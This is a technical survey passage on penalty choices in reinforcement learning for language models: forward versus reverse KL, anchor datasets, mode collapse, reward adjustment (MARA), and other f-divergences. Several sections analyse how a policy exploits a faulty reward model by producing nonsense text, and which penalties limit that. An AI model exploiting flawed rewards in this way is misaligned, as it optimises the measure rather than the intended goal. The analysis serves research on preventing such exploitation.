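In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the second kind. Before reinforcement learning, they collect answers from the starting model and keep the correct answers to questions it nearly always solves. They then train the policy to keep predicting those answers. They call the result an "anchor dataset", but it contains no human answers.

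An anchor built from human text agrees with one built from reference-model samples only if the reference model already writes as people do. Suppose people choose between two phrasings 70:30, and the reference model chooses between them 95:5. The policy starts reinforcement learning as a copy of the reference model, so reference samples have no effect on average at first. Human text has an effect from the first step, because the policy starts 0.32 nats from the human distribution and the loss pushes the rarer phrasing up with a strength of 0.25α. If reward training later removes that phrasing, reference samples pull it back towards 5% and human text pulls it back towards 30%.

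Human text can thus correct habits the model had before reinforcement learning, which reference samples can only preserve. But it can also undo improvements. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the smallest model gave true answers 54.6% of the time after reward training alone, but 29.7% when pretraining text was mixed in, slightly below the original GPT-3's 31.2%. The largest model's score fell from 75.5% to 71.2%. The pretraining documents came mostly from the web, so a plausible explanation is that predicting them brought back some of the misconceptions they contain.

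Human text may also be harder for a model to learn from. Yu and colleagues report that training on expert solutions that differ too much from a model's own way of writing can damage its existing abilities. Some developers therefore replace these solutions with the model's own correct answers or with its rewrites of the expert solutions. The survey also cites work by Chandra and colleagues, in which reasoning paraphrased by a language model could be better training material than reasoning written by hand, even when the paraphrases contained errors. These replacements may improve performance, but they anchor training to a model's language instead of human language.

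### Limits of the corpus

The argument that dropping a form incurs an unlimited penalty applies to the distribution p, but training uses a finite sample from p. InstructGPT's run included about two million pretraining examples, eight for each of its 256,000 answers. A form that occurs in one document in a million would have appeared about twice. Dropping a form that never appears in the sample incurs no penalty, and the model that best fits the sample gives that form zero probability.

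A small sample also makes the anchor noisy. When Ouyang and colleagues used four pretraining examples per answer instead of eight, the policy often got worse at predicting pretraining text during training, despite the anchor. Repeating a small dataset leads to overfitting. Their supervised models were trained on about 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations, and began to predict unseen demonstrations less well after one pass through the data. People still preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

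A more basic limit is that the supervised loss only trains the model to predict the next word after the prompts and prefixes in the human data. During reinforcement learning, the policy answers task prompts and continues its own earlier words, which may resemble nothing in that data. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. In principle, a policy could continue web pages in normal English but solve mathematics problems in a private shorthand, without any increase in the supervised loss. The same parameters produce both kinds of text, so training on one probably affects the other, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

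A small experiment by Lowe and colleagues shows that supervised training sometimes corrects only the words it covers. Two agents with ten words for ten types of object first developed their own code through self-play. Supervised training on four of the words then corrected those four but left the others unchanged, so several words now meant the same thing and the code no longer worked. When supervised training came first, self-play gave the remaining words sensible meanings.

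The anchor also does little to stop the policy from adding strange text. A related result concerns tokenization. A tokenizer always splits a given string in the same way, but a model also gives some probability to other splits, such as "t" followed by "he" for "the", which never occur in training data. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that removing all such sequences and rescaling the rest lowers forward KL by −log Z, where Z is the probability that the model originally gave to the remaining sequences. By the same reasoning, a policy that moves a share ε of its probability to nonsense, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged, raises forward KL by −ln(1 − ε). This is 0.01 nats for 1% nonsense and only 0.69 nats for 50%.

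A faulty reward can easily exceed this cost. Suppose that nonsense earns Δ more than ordinary text. A policy with a share ε of nonsense gains

Δε + α ln(1 − ε),

which is highest at ε = 1 − α/Δ whenever Δ is larger than α. With Δ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the best policy writes nonsense 90% of the time. If the reference model gives that nonsense a probability of 10⁻¹², a reverse KL penalty of the same weight holds it to about two in a hundred million.

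### Better data, a larger weight, or both anchors

Defenders of the supervised anchor can answer some of these objections by collecting human text that matches the task. Lu and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between their human corpus and their game contributed to the late collapse. Matched data would apply the anchor to the prompts the policy receives, but such data are scarce. OpenAI had billions of words of general web text for InstructGPT, but only about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for the task itself. The shortage is worse for long chains of thought, because people seldom write out their reasoning at such length. Even with matched data, the penalty for nonsense remains −ln(1 − ε), and the policy still has to continue its own text.

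Increasing α reduces the incentive to write nonsense, and in the example above, an α of 0.5 or more removes it entirely. But the loss protects bad forms as strongly as good ones. With α = 0.5, the low-scoring form from the first example would keep a share of 3.4% instead of 0.5%, which is good if it is an unusual turn of phrase but bad if it is a common mistake. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward fell as γ increased, and that different tests needed different values of γ.

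The reply with the best experimental support is to use both anchors, so that each compensates for the other's weakness. Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β while keeping the pretraining mix. Human raters gave poor scores to the models with β = 0 and β = 2, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty was therefore still needed alongside the mix, and increasing it a hundredfold had not removed the need for the mix.

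## The case that the target matters more than the direction

The arguments for both anchors start from what each direction of KL penalises. GX-Chen and colleagues think this is a poor starting point when training also includes a reward. In their experiment with a two-humped distribution, a flexible model fitted both humps with either direction of KL, so the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" may be poor guides to how a large network behaves. They start instead from the target distribution, the policy that would score highest on the whole objective, reward and penalty together. If that target concentrates on one answer, better training only brings the model closer to it.

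*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), by contrast, attributes the loss of variety to the mode-seeking character of reverse KL, and Li and colleagues also treat the choice of divergence as a neglected cause. GX-Chen and colleagues have softened their own position slightly. In their October 2025 preprint, they wrote that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, "rather than the type of KL". In the abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), they write that the type of penalty helps determine the target's shape. On this account, direction matters, but its effect has to be worked out from the target.

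### The optimum under a forward KL penalty

With a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(R(y)/β), as derived earlier. With a forward KL penalty, the objective becomes

J_fwd(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) log [π_ref(y) / π(y)].

Suppose the policy has a little probability to spare. Giving it to answer y improves the objective at the rate

R(y) + β π_ref(y) / π(y).

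The first term is the extra reward. The second is the reduction in the penalty, which is large when the policy rarely writes an answer that the reference model writes often. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise the objective. Calling the common rate Λ and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)).

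Λ must be larger than the highest reward, and the probabilities must sum to 1. Their sum grows without limit as Λ falls towards the highest reward and shrinks to zero as Λ rises, so exactly one value of Λ works.

If the human distribution p replaces π_ref, this formula also gives the optimum for the supervised anchor, because the two objectives then differ only by the entropy of p, which is constant. The formula gives the 0.5% share that the supervised anchor preserved for a low-scoring form in the previous section.

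### Three answers under both penalties

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, reverse KL | Optimum, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 45% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| B | 1 | 5% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 0.005% | 4.8% |

Under reverse KL, each right answer gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over the wrong one. Under forward KL, Λ has to satisfy 0.05/(Λ − 1) + 0.05/Λ = 1, which gives Λ = 1.0525.

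Both optima keep A and B at 9 to 1, their ratio in the reference model. Forward KL covers more of the reference distribution, but the extra coverage goes to the wrong answer rather than the rarer right one.

With only two reward levels, changing the direction has the same effect on the target as changing β. Each penalty multiplies the probabilities of all right answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, so the two directions define the same family of policies. A reverse KL penalty with β = 0.33 would reproduce the forward KL column exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests considering the share of right answers that a given β implies. A target of 90% requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right a tenth of the time, and twice that if it is right half the time. Comparing the two directions at the same β may therefore mostly compare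 different penalty strengths.

The targets differ more for answers that the reference model never writes. The reverse KL optimum gives them no probability. The forward KL penalty averages only over the reference model's answers, so it does not apply to them, and they can get most of the probability if they score higher than everything the reference model can write. This is the supervised anchor's weakness against nonsense, noted earlier. If a fourth answer, D, has a reference probability of zero and a reward of 2, then Λ is 2, the right answers keep 5% between them, C keeps 2.5%, and D gets the remaining 92.5%. Real language models give every string some probability, but a string with a tiny reference probability and an inflated reward behaves similarly.

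### How rewards and reference probabilities determine diversity

The normalising constant cancels when one compares two answers under the reverse KL optimum, which leaves

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β.

GX-Chen and colleagues draw most of their conclusions from this equation.

When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability in the target depends only on the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 in reward makes the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. This matters most when a reward model gives graded scores, because two equally good answers will seldom receive exactly the same score. The target then puts almost all of its probability on the answer that happened to score highest.

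If two answers have the same reward, the second term is zero, so β has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities, as with A and B above. Lowering β removes wrong answers but never makes a rare right answer more likely relative to a common right one.

When a rarer answer has the higher reward, one value of β makes the two equally likely:

β = [R(y₂) − R(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

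In one simulation, the more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The relative probabilities of the two answers are sensitive to β. By the equation above, the rarer answer is 1.8 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1 and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

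The first of these results is much weaker under forward KL. For two answers with a reference probability of 0.5 each, rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.001, the forward KL optimum favours the better answer by only about 200 to 1. That still looks like collapse to a user who samples a dozen answers, but the worse answer keeps a probability of about 0.5%, which further training could build on. So the direction greatly affects how much probability worse answers keep, though it doesn't affect the balance between equally good ones.

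Studies use the word "collapse" in different senses. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A 9 to 1 split between two right answers fails that standard, even when the reference model had the same split and the optimum has therefore lost no variety among right answers. Many other studies use "collapse" to mean a loss of variety relative to the starting model, and the result for equal rewards predicts no such loss.

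### Why a forward KL penalty does not give a forward KL gradient

With a reverse KL penalty, training follows the gradient of KL(π || π*), a reverse KL divergence from a fixed target π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, training with a forward KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence from any fixed target.

A forward KL gradient towards a fixed distribution h pushes the logit of answer i with a strength of h_i − π_i. The forward-penalised reward, like the supervised anchor earlier, pushes it with a strength of

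π_i (R_i − R̄) + β (π_ref,i − π_i),

where R̄ is again the average reward. To make the two agree, h would have to include the term π_i (R_i − R̄), which changes whenever the policy changes.

A forward KL gradient vanishes only when the policy equals h, so in the three-answer example the only candidate for h is the optimum, with shares of 85.7%, 9.5% and 4.8%. If the policy currently gives each answer a third, a forward KL gradient towards the optimum pushes the logit of B down with a strength of 0.24, because B has more than its final share. The forward-penalised reward pushes it up with a strength of 0.08, because B is right and the policy is still wrong a third of the time. The two methods have the same optimum but move towards it differently. The summary of the conference paper accordingly includes a warning that the target under a forward KL penalty may not be mass-covering.

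Following a true forward KL gradient towards π* would require supervised training on samples from π*, which are hard to obtain. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods such as STaR and RAFT approximate this by generating answers, keeping those with high rewards and training the model to predict them. When the target is the reference model restricted to right answers, only forward KL is usable. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that reverse KL from this target is infinite for any policy that is ever wrong, which includes every ordinary language model.

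### Adjusting the rewards

If the target is the problem, a developer can define a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the condition for two answers to be equally likely and adjust the rewards so that every good answer meets it, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA).

The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. In each batch, the program finds the good answer z with the highest reference probability. Every good answer y then receives the reward

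R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)],

and answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Good answers that the reference model considers unlikely get a bonus exactly large enough to cancel their disadvantage. In the three-answer example, z is A, and the reward for B rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. The reverse KL optimum then gives A and B 50% each and C 0.0025%. The method needs no measure of diversity, since a program that computes the KL penalty already has the log-probabilities.

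GX-Chen and colleagues also describe a second version, which leaves the reward of each good answer at R(z) and replaces π_ref(y) with π_ref(z) in the penalty. The two versions have the same gradient under reverse KL but not under forward KL. In the three-answer example, the first version overshoots and gives B 76% and A 20%, whereas the second gives them 47.7% each. GX-Chen and colleagues show equal shares in simulations with both directions, but the formula for the forward KL optimum supports this only for the second version.

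An entropy bonus offers a milder correction. If the objective includes a reverse KL penalty with weight β and an entropy bonus with weight η, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(R(y)/(β+η)).

The exponent flattens the reference distribution. With β and η both at 0.05, it reduces the 9 to 1 ratio between A and B to 3 to 1. But the bonus applies to bad answers as well as good ones, and small differences in reward still lead to very large differences in probability when both weights are small.

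A different approach is to change the reference distribution. *SAGE* keeps the KL penalty to protect against flaws in the reward, but reshapes the reference using signals such as the model's uncertainty while it reasons.

### Experiments with adjusted rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three kinds of task. In the simplest, they asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several random seeds and several values of β, from 0.001 upwards. With the ordinary reverse KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers nearly equally often and still learned the format. With either direction of KL, MARA matched ordinary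 training on correctness and exceeded it on variety across checkpoints.

For the second task, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real user requests, using a reward model to score its answers. They then sampled ten answers to each of a separate set of creative prompts and scored these answers with a different reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

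| Model | Reward on test prompts | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct ideas in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Both versions of MARA scored higher than GRPO and RLOO on reward, wording and distinct ideas. However, the standard errors for distinct ideas are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version's lead on that measure is well within the noise. Semantic diversity fell in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it. The forward KL version did at least as well as the reverse KL version in every column. The gaps are mostly about one standard error, but they do not support the idea that direction is unimportant once the target is right.

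The third task was to design molecules for drug discovery. A chemical language model writes molecules as strings, and the reward combines simulated strength of binding to a protein, general suitability as a drug and whether software can find a way to synthesise the molecule. Diversity is useful here because researchers want many different candidates from a fixed number of expensive evaluations. With 10,000 evaluations, REINVENT, an established algorithm, found on average 6,569 different molecules with a reward above 0.80, and MARA found 6,834. Above 0.85, REINVENT found 1,614 and MARA found 1,796. In a stricter version of the task, which accepted only one common type of chemical reaction, REINVENT found 5,433 molecules above 0.80 and 1,098 above 0.85, while MARA found 5,635 and 1,235.

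These gains are small and depend on the settings. The figures above come from runs with a reward weight of 128. At a weight of 256, REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons, and at 512 MARA found more in all four. MARA also did not clearly increase structural variety. In the first comparison, REINVENT's sets contained an average of 67 clearly dissimilar molecules and MARA's contained 59. The other three comparisons were nearly level.

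### Training that stops before the optimum

The analysis of targets describes a policy that has fully optimized its objective, and GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real training may stop earlier. Their experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 suggests that this difference matters. Both numbers earned the same reward, so an optimal policy would have kept the original model's ratio between them. Instead, in nearly every run the policy stopped writing one of the numbers. The target cannot explain this result unless the original model hardly ever wrote that number.

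Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training. Under exact gradient ascent on the average reward, the log-ratio between two answers changes at the rate

π_i (R_i − R̄) − π_j (R_j − R̄).

Each answer's update is multiplied by its current probability, so when two right answers have equal rewards, the more common one receives the larger update, becomes more common still and then receives an even larger one. In the three-answer example without a penalty, this turns the 9 to 1 ratio between A and B into about 80 to 1 by the time the policy is 99% accurate. Sinha and colleagues hold that the result applies regardless of KL regularisation, but the equation includes only the reward. A KL penalty adds a pull back towards the reference ratio, though a weak penalty may take a long time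 to restore it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the path taken during training matters. Its tasks have several right solutions, and a program identifies which one the model has found. Variety is measured as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this chance was lower after RLVR than before it in 14 of 15 comparisons. A separate test with a smaller model varied β, the weight of a KL penalty towards the initial policy. A larger β preserved more variety but reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts. At the exact optimum, β would not have affected the variety among right answers, so these policies can't have reached it.

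The assumption that a language model is flexible enough to fit its target is also open to question. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tests it on sequences of three symbols, each drawn from three options. A sequence is right if its first and last symbols match, but the policy conditions each symbol only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the ideal target. With β = 0.1, the policy put 97% of its probability on one of the nine right sequences. Training the same kind of policy with forward KL towards the right sequences kept it much closer to the target distribution, but only 39% of its output was right, barely above the 35% it started with. Direction clearly matters in this example, though neither choice works well.

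The same work reports that a policy able to represent the target also collapsed at small β when training began from the original model. Strong early pressure towards right answers drove it to a single sequence before it could approach the target. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. A good target is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, and how a developer lowers β over training may matter as much as its final value.

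Sinha and colleagues propose changing the updates directly by dividing each answer's reward by its current frequency. If 12 of 16 sampled answers are A and 2 are B, and each earns a reward of 1, A's reward becomes 1/0.75, or 1.33, and B's becomes 1/0.125, or 8. With equal rewards, the policy settles on equal shares, much as it would under MARA, but the correction depends on the policy's current outputs instead of the reference model. In a two-dimensional grid with several equally good end points, the correction reduced the distance from the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method requires recognising when two outputs are the same answer, which is easy for grid positions but hard for essays.

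### Giving every good answer equal weight

MARA's target gives the same probability to every text above the threshold. The user wanted exactly that in the task with 1 and 2, but it is a strong assumption elsewhere. MARA bases the reward for every good answer on R(z), so if the threshold is 0.8, an answer that scored 0.99 loses its advantage over one that scored 0.81. A higher threshold reduces this problem but leaves fewer answers to share the probability. D'Aliberti and colleagues make the related point that counting solutions does not measure their worth, since one that passes the check may still be riskier or more expensive than another.

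Language poses a difficulty because most differences between texts are not differences between ideas. Suppose a program checks only the final answer. The reference model gives ten fluent solutions a probability of 5% each, and a million garbled texts that happen to end in the right answer a probability of 10⁻¹² each. Under the ordinary reverse KL penalty, the garbled texts together keep about two millionths of the total probability of right answers. Under MARA's exact target, each garbled text is as likely as a fluent solution, so the fluent solutions together get about 0.001% of that total.

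Actual training would not go that far, because MARA adjusts the reward only for texts that the policy generates, and the policy would almost never generate most of the garbled ones. When one does appear, it receives a bonus of 24.6β only because the reference model assigns it a low probability. Among correct answers, MARA removes the protection against strange language that the reverse KL penalty was meant to provide. A grader that also scores fluency would exclude such texts, and the strict format in the task with 1 and 2 partly served this purpose. Another option is to give equal weight to solutions instead of texts. D'Aliberti and colleagues do this by storing one correct example of each solution the policy generates and training on all of them equally, but their method needs a program that can tell one solution from another.

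## The case for divergences between the two

The earlier example involved two changes, strange strings and a dropped form, and each direction of KL penalised one heavily and the other lightly. Some researchers therefore look for a measure that penalises both more evenly, or one that penalises strange output more heavily than either direction of KL does.

### The f-divergence family

Both KL divergences belong to a family called the f-divergences. For a fixed distribution q and any convex function f with f(1) = 0,

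D_f(π || q) = Σ q(y) f(u), where u = π(y)/q(y).

The ratio u is near 0 for a text that the policy has dropped and very large for one that it has added, so the shape of f at these two extremes sets the penalty for each change. The table applies six members of the family to the earlier example, in which each change involved 10% of the probability.

| Divergence | f(u) | Policy drops a form | Policy adds strange strings |
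|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log u | 2.44 | 0.105 |
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0.105 | 2.44 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Total variation | ½ \|u − 1\| | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 0.111 | 10 billion |
| α family, at α = 0.5 | (u^α − αu − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)) | 0.205 | 0.205 |

Jensen–Shannon compares each distribution with the average of the two, and total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The α family approaches forward KL as α falls to 0 and reverse KL as α rises to 1. At α = 2 it equals half the chi-squared divergence, so chi-squared lies outside this range, beyond reverse KL.

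The even-handed measures also stay within a fixed limit, even if the policy writes nothing that the reference would write. With the functions above, the limits are 1.39 for Jensen–Shannon, 1 for total variation, and 4 for the α family at 0.5. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the whole penalty.

Notation varies between papers. The function −log u gives forward KL when the policy is in the numerator of u, but reverse KL when it is in the denominator. Replacing f(u) with u f(1/u) converts between the two orders (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*). *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) runs α in the opposite direction from the table, from reverse KL at 0 to forward KL at 1, so its values are converted below to the table's scale. Some papers also halve chi-squared or Jensen–Shannon, which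 changes how strong the penalty is at a given weight.

Researchers use these divergences in two ways. They can replace the KL penalty in the reward objective with D_f(π || π_ref), or choose a target distribution p in advance and train the policy to minimise D_f(π || p). With π* as the target, the two uses match for reverse KL, but GX-Chen and colleagues proved that no such match is possible for forward KL. A finding about one use may therefore not hold for the other.

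### The optimum under any penalty

With an f-divergence as the penalty, the objective is

J_f(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Giving answer y slightly more probability improves the objective at the rate R(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f′ is the slope of f. At the optimum, this rate has the same value λ for every answer that keeps some probability. Solving for the ratio gives

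π(y)/π_ref(y) = (f′)⁻¹((R(y) − λ)/β),

where this is positive, with λ set so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, so the ratio is exp((R(y) − λ)/β − 1), the exponential reweighting derived earlier. For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, and the ratio is β/(λ − R(y)), also as before. For chi-squared, f′(u) = 2(u − 1), so the ratio is 1 + (R(y) − λ)/(2β). This ratio rises linearly with the reward, and answers whose reward is more than 2β below λ get no probability. Total variation has no such formula because its slope takes only two values. Moving a unit of probability to a better answer increases the penalty by β, so an answer keeps its probability unless its reward is more than β below that of the best answer, in which case all of its probability moves to the best answer.

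In the general formula, the ratio for an answer depends only on its reward. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the proportions they had in the reference model under both KLs, Jensen–Shannon, chi-squared and the α family. None of these divergences would change the 9 to 1 split between the right answers A and B in the earlier example.

### Preference training with other divergences

Wang and colleagues used this optimum to generalise DPO, in a method called f-DPO. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Rearranging the optimum gives

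R(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ.

Both answers respond to the same prompt and so share the same λ, which disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss for a pair in which people preferred y₁ is

−log σ(β f′(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β f′(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))).

A more obvious derivation puts a normalising constant inside f′, where it multiplies the ratio. The constant cancels for reverse KL, because the logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition, but it generally does not for other divergences. Estimating it would take many samples per prompt.

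For λ to cancel, every answer must also have positive probability at the optimum. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds if the reference gives every answer positive probability, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at zero. Forward and reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon, and the α family between 0 and 1 meet both conditions on f′, but chi-squared and total variation do not. Under chi-squared, an answer's probability can reach exactly zero, and the equation then no longer determines its reward.

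In 2023, they tested the method on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between dialogue responses. They sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety.

| Penalty | Alignment accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
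| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy mostly falls as variety rises. Jensen–Shannon gives nearly the same results as reverse KL, although its formula treats the two distributions symmetrically. The setting α = 0.5 beats α = 0.7 in every column, so the results do not follow a smooth curve. The variety measures are based on words and probabilities rather than ideas.

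Training became unstable when Wang and colleagues used forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of reverse KL in the reward for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to predict future reward. These penalties varied over a much wider range than reverse KL, which made the reward hard to predict. Moving the penalty into a separate loss worked better.

### Penalties against an exploited reward

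The upper limits on the symmetric divergences matter most when the reward has a flaw. Suppose every ordinary answer gets a reward of 0, but one nonsensical text gets 1 because of an error in the reward model. The reference model gives that text a probability of one in a million, and β is 0.05. The general formula and the rule for total variation give the following optimal policies.

| Penalty | Share of output that is the faulty text |
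|---|---|
| Forward KL | 95% |
| α = 0.5 | 99% |
| Reverse KL | 99.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | almost 100% |
| Total variation | 100% |
| Chi-squared | 0.001% |

Jensen–Shannon does worse here than either KL. Its largest possible penalty is 1.39β, or about 0.07, which is too small to offset the faulty text's reward of 1. Under chi-squared, the same text becomes only about 11 times as likely as it was in the reference model.

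Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for chi-squared on statistical grounds. A reward model trained on the reference model's answers is reliable only on similar answers. They measure how well those answers cover a policy by averaging π/π_ref over the policy's output, and this average equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. If the policy is the reference distribution restricted to a hundredth of its probability mass, the average is 100, while reverse KL is only ln 100, or about 4.6.

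Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u and clips extreme values. The logarithm adds a KL penalty, which the derivation needs because chi-squared alone fails the condition at zero. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of human comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy grows with that policy's coverage number. For DPO, the number of comparisons can grow with the coverage number of the worst policy the model could represent. They also prove that DPO with an added supervised loss on the reference model's answers does not have χPO's guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models.

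The guarantee assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the rewards implied by the policies stay within a fixed range. It also weakens exponentially as the range of the true reward grows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, χPO's optimum raises an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 21, compared with 485 million under KL alone. But it can reduce an answer's probability about as far as KL can, so it does little to prevent forms from being dropped.

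Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar recommendation from a different starting point. They assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation r on the original model's outputs. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the original model and each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward. If r is 0.8, the measured gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer rules out a loss.

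They tested this by training a language model against a small reward model and using a larger one's score as the true reward. The original model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. At the best weight for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. Chi-squared was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and worked over a wider range of weights. The wider range would help a developer who cannot measure the true reward and so cannot find the best weight.

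These studies compare finished policies or train models on a fixed dataset. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses a model that collects preferences as it learns. In each round the model answers a prompt twice, receives a preference between the answers and updates its estimate of the reward. One of the paper's two algorithms adds a bonus for answers whose reward is uncertain. The other samples more often where a small error in the estimated reward would change the optimal policy most. The size of that change depends on the slope of (f′)⁻¹.

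The bonus algorithm's total shortfall over T rounds provably grows only as log T, and the shortfall of the policy learned by the sampling algorithm shrinks as 1/T. The proofs assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and the same conditions on f as f-DPO. The constant in the bounds is 1 for reverse KL, at least 1 for forward KL, and below 1 for both chi-squared plus KL and the sum of forward and reverse KL. In simulations with ten possible actions and no language model, the two penalties with constants below 1 also gave smaller shortfalls than reverse KL.

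However, Wu and colleagues measure each shortfall against the best policy for that penalty, so a smaller shortfall means that the model learns its own optimum faster, not that the optimum is better for users. The sum of the two KLs is still interesting as an anchor, because it is about 2.54 for either the dropped form or the strange strings. Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric, but it is only 0.072 for each.

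### Approaching a fixed target

Developers who fix the target first decide which texts are acceptable before they choose a divergence. Go and colleagues considered three kinds of target. The first is the original model restricted to texts that pass a test, such as containing a certain word. The second is π*, the reward-weighted distribution from earlier. The third is the original model adjusted to match an overall statistic, such as half of all biographies being about women.

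Their method, f-DPG, uses the gradient

∇D_f(π || p) = E_{y∼π}[f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇ log π(y)].

Training therefore works like ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward for each text y sampled from the policy is −f′(π(y)/p(y)). The samples come from the policy for every divergence, including forward KL. The table gives these rewards for two texts, omitting a constant that does not affect the average gradient.

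| Divergence | Text 1,000 times likelier under the target | Text 1,000 times likelier under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Reverse KL | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 6.2 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives very large rewards to texts that the policy rarely samples, which makes its gradient noisy. Reverse KL strongly discourages texts that are very unlikely under the target. In experiments that mostly started from the smallest GPT-2 model, Go and colleagues found that different divergences did best on different tasks.

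| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score but low entropy; Jensen–Shannon came closest to the target overall |
| Including a given word | Forward KL did worst, even when measured by forward KL |
| Gender balance in biographies | Reverse KL did best, with lower entropy |
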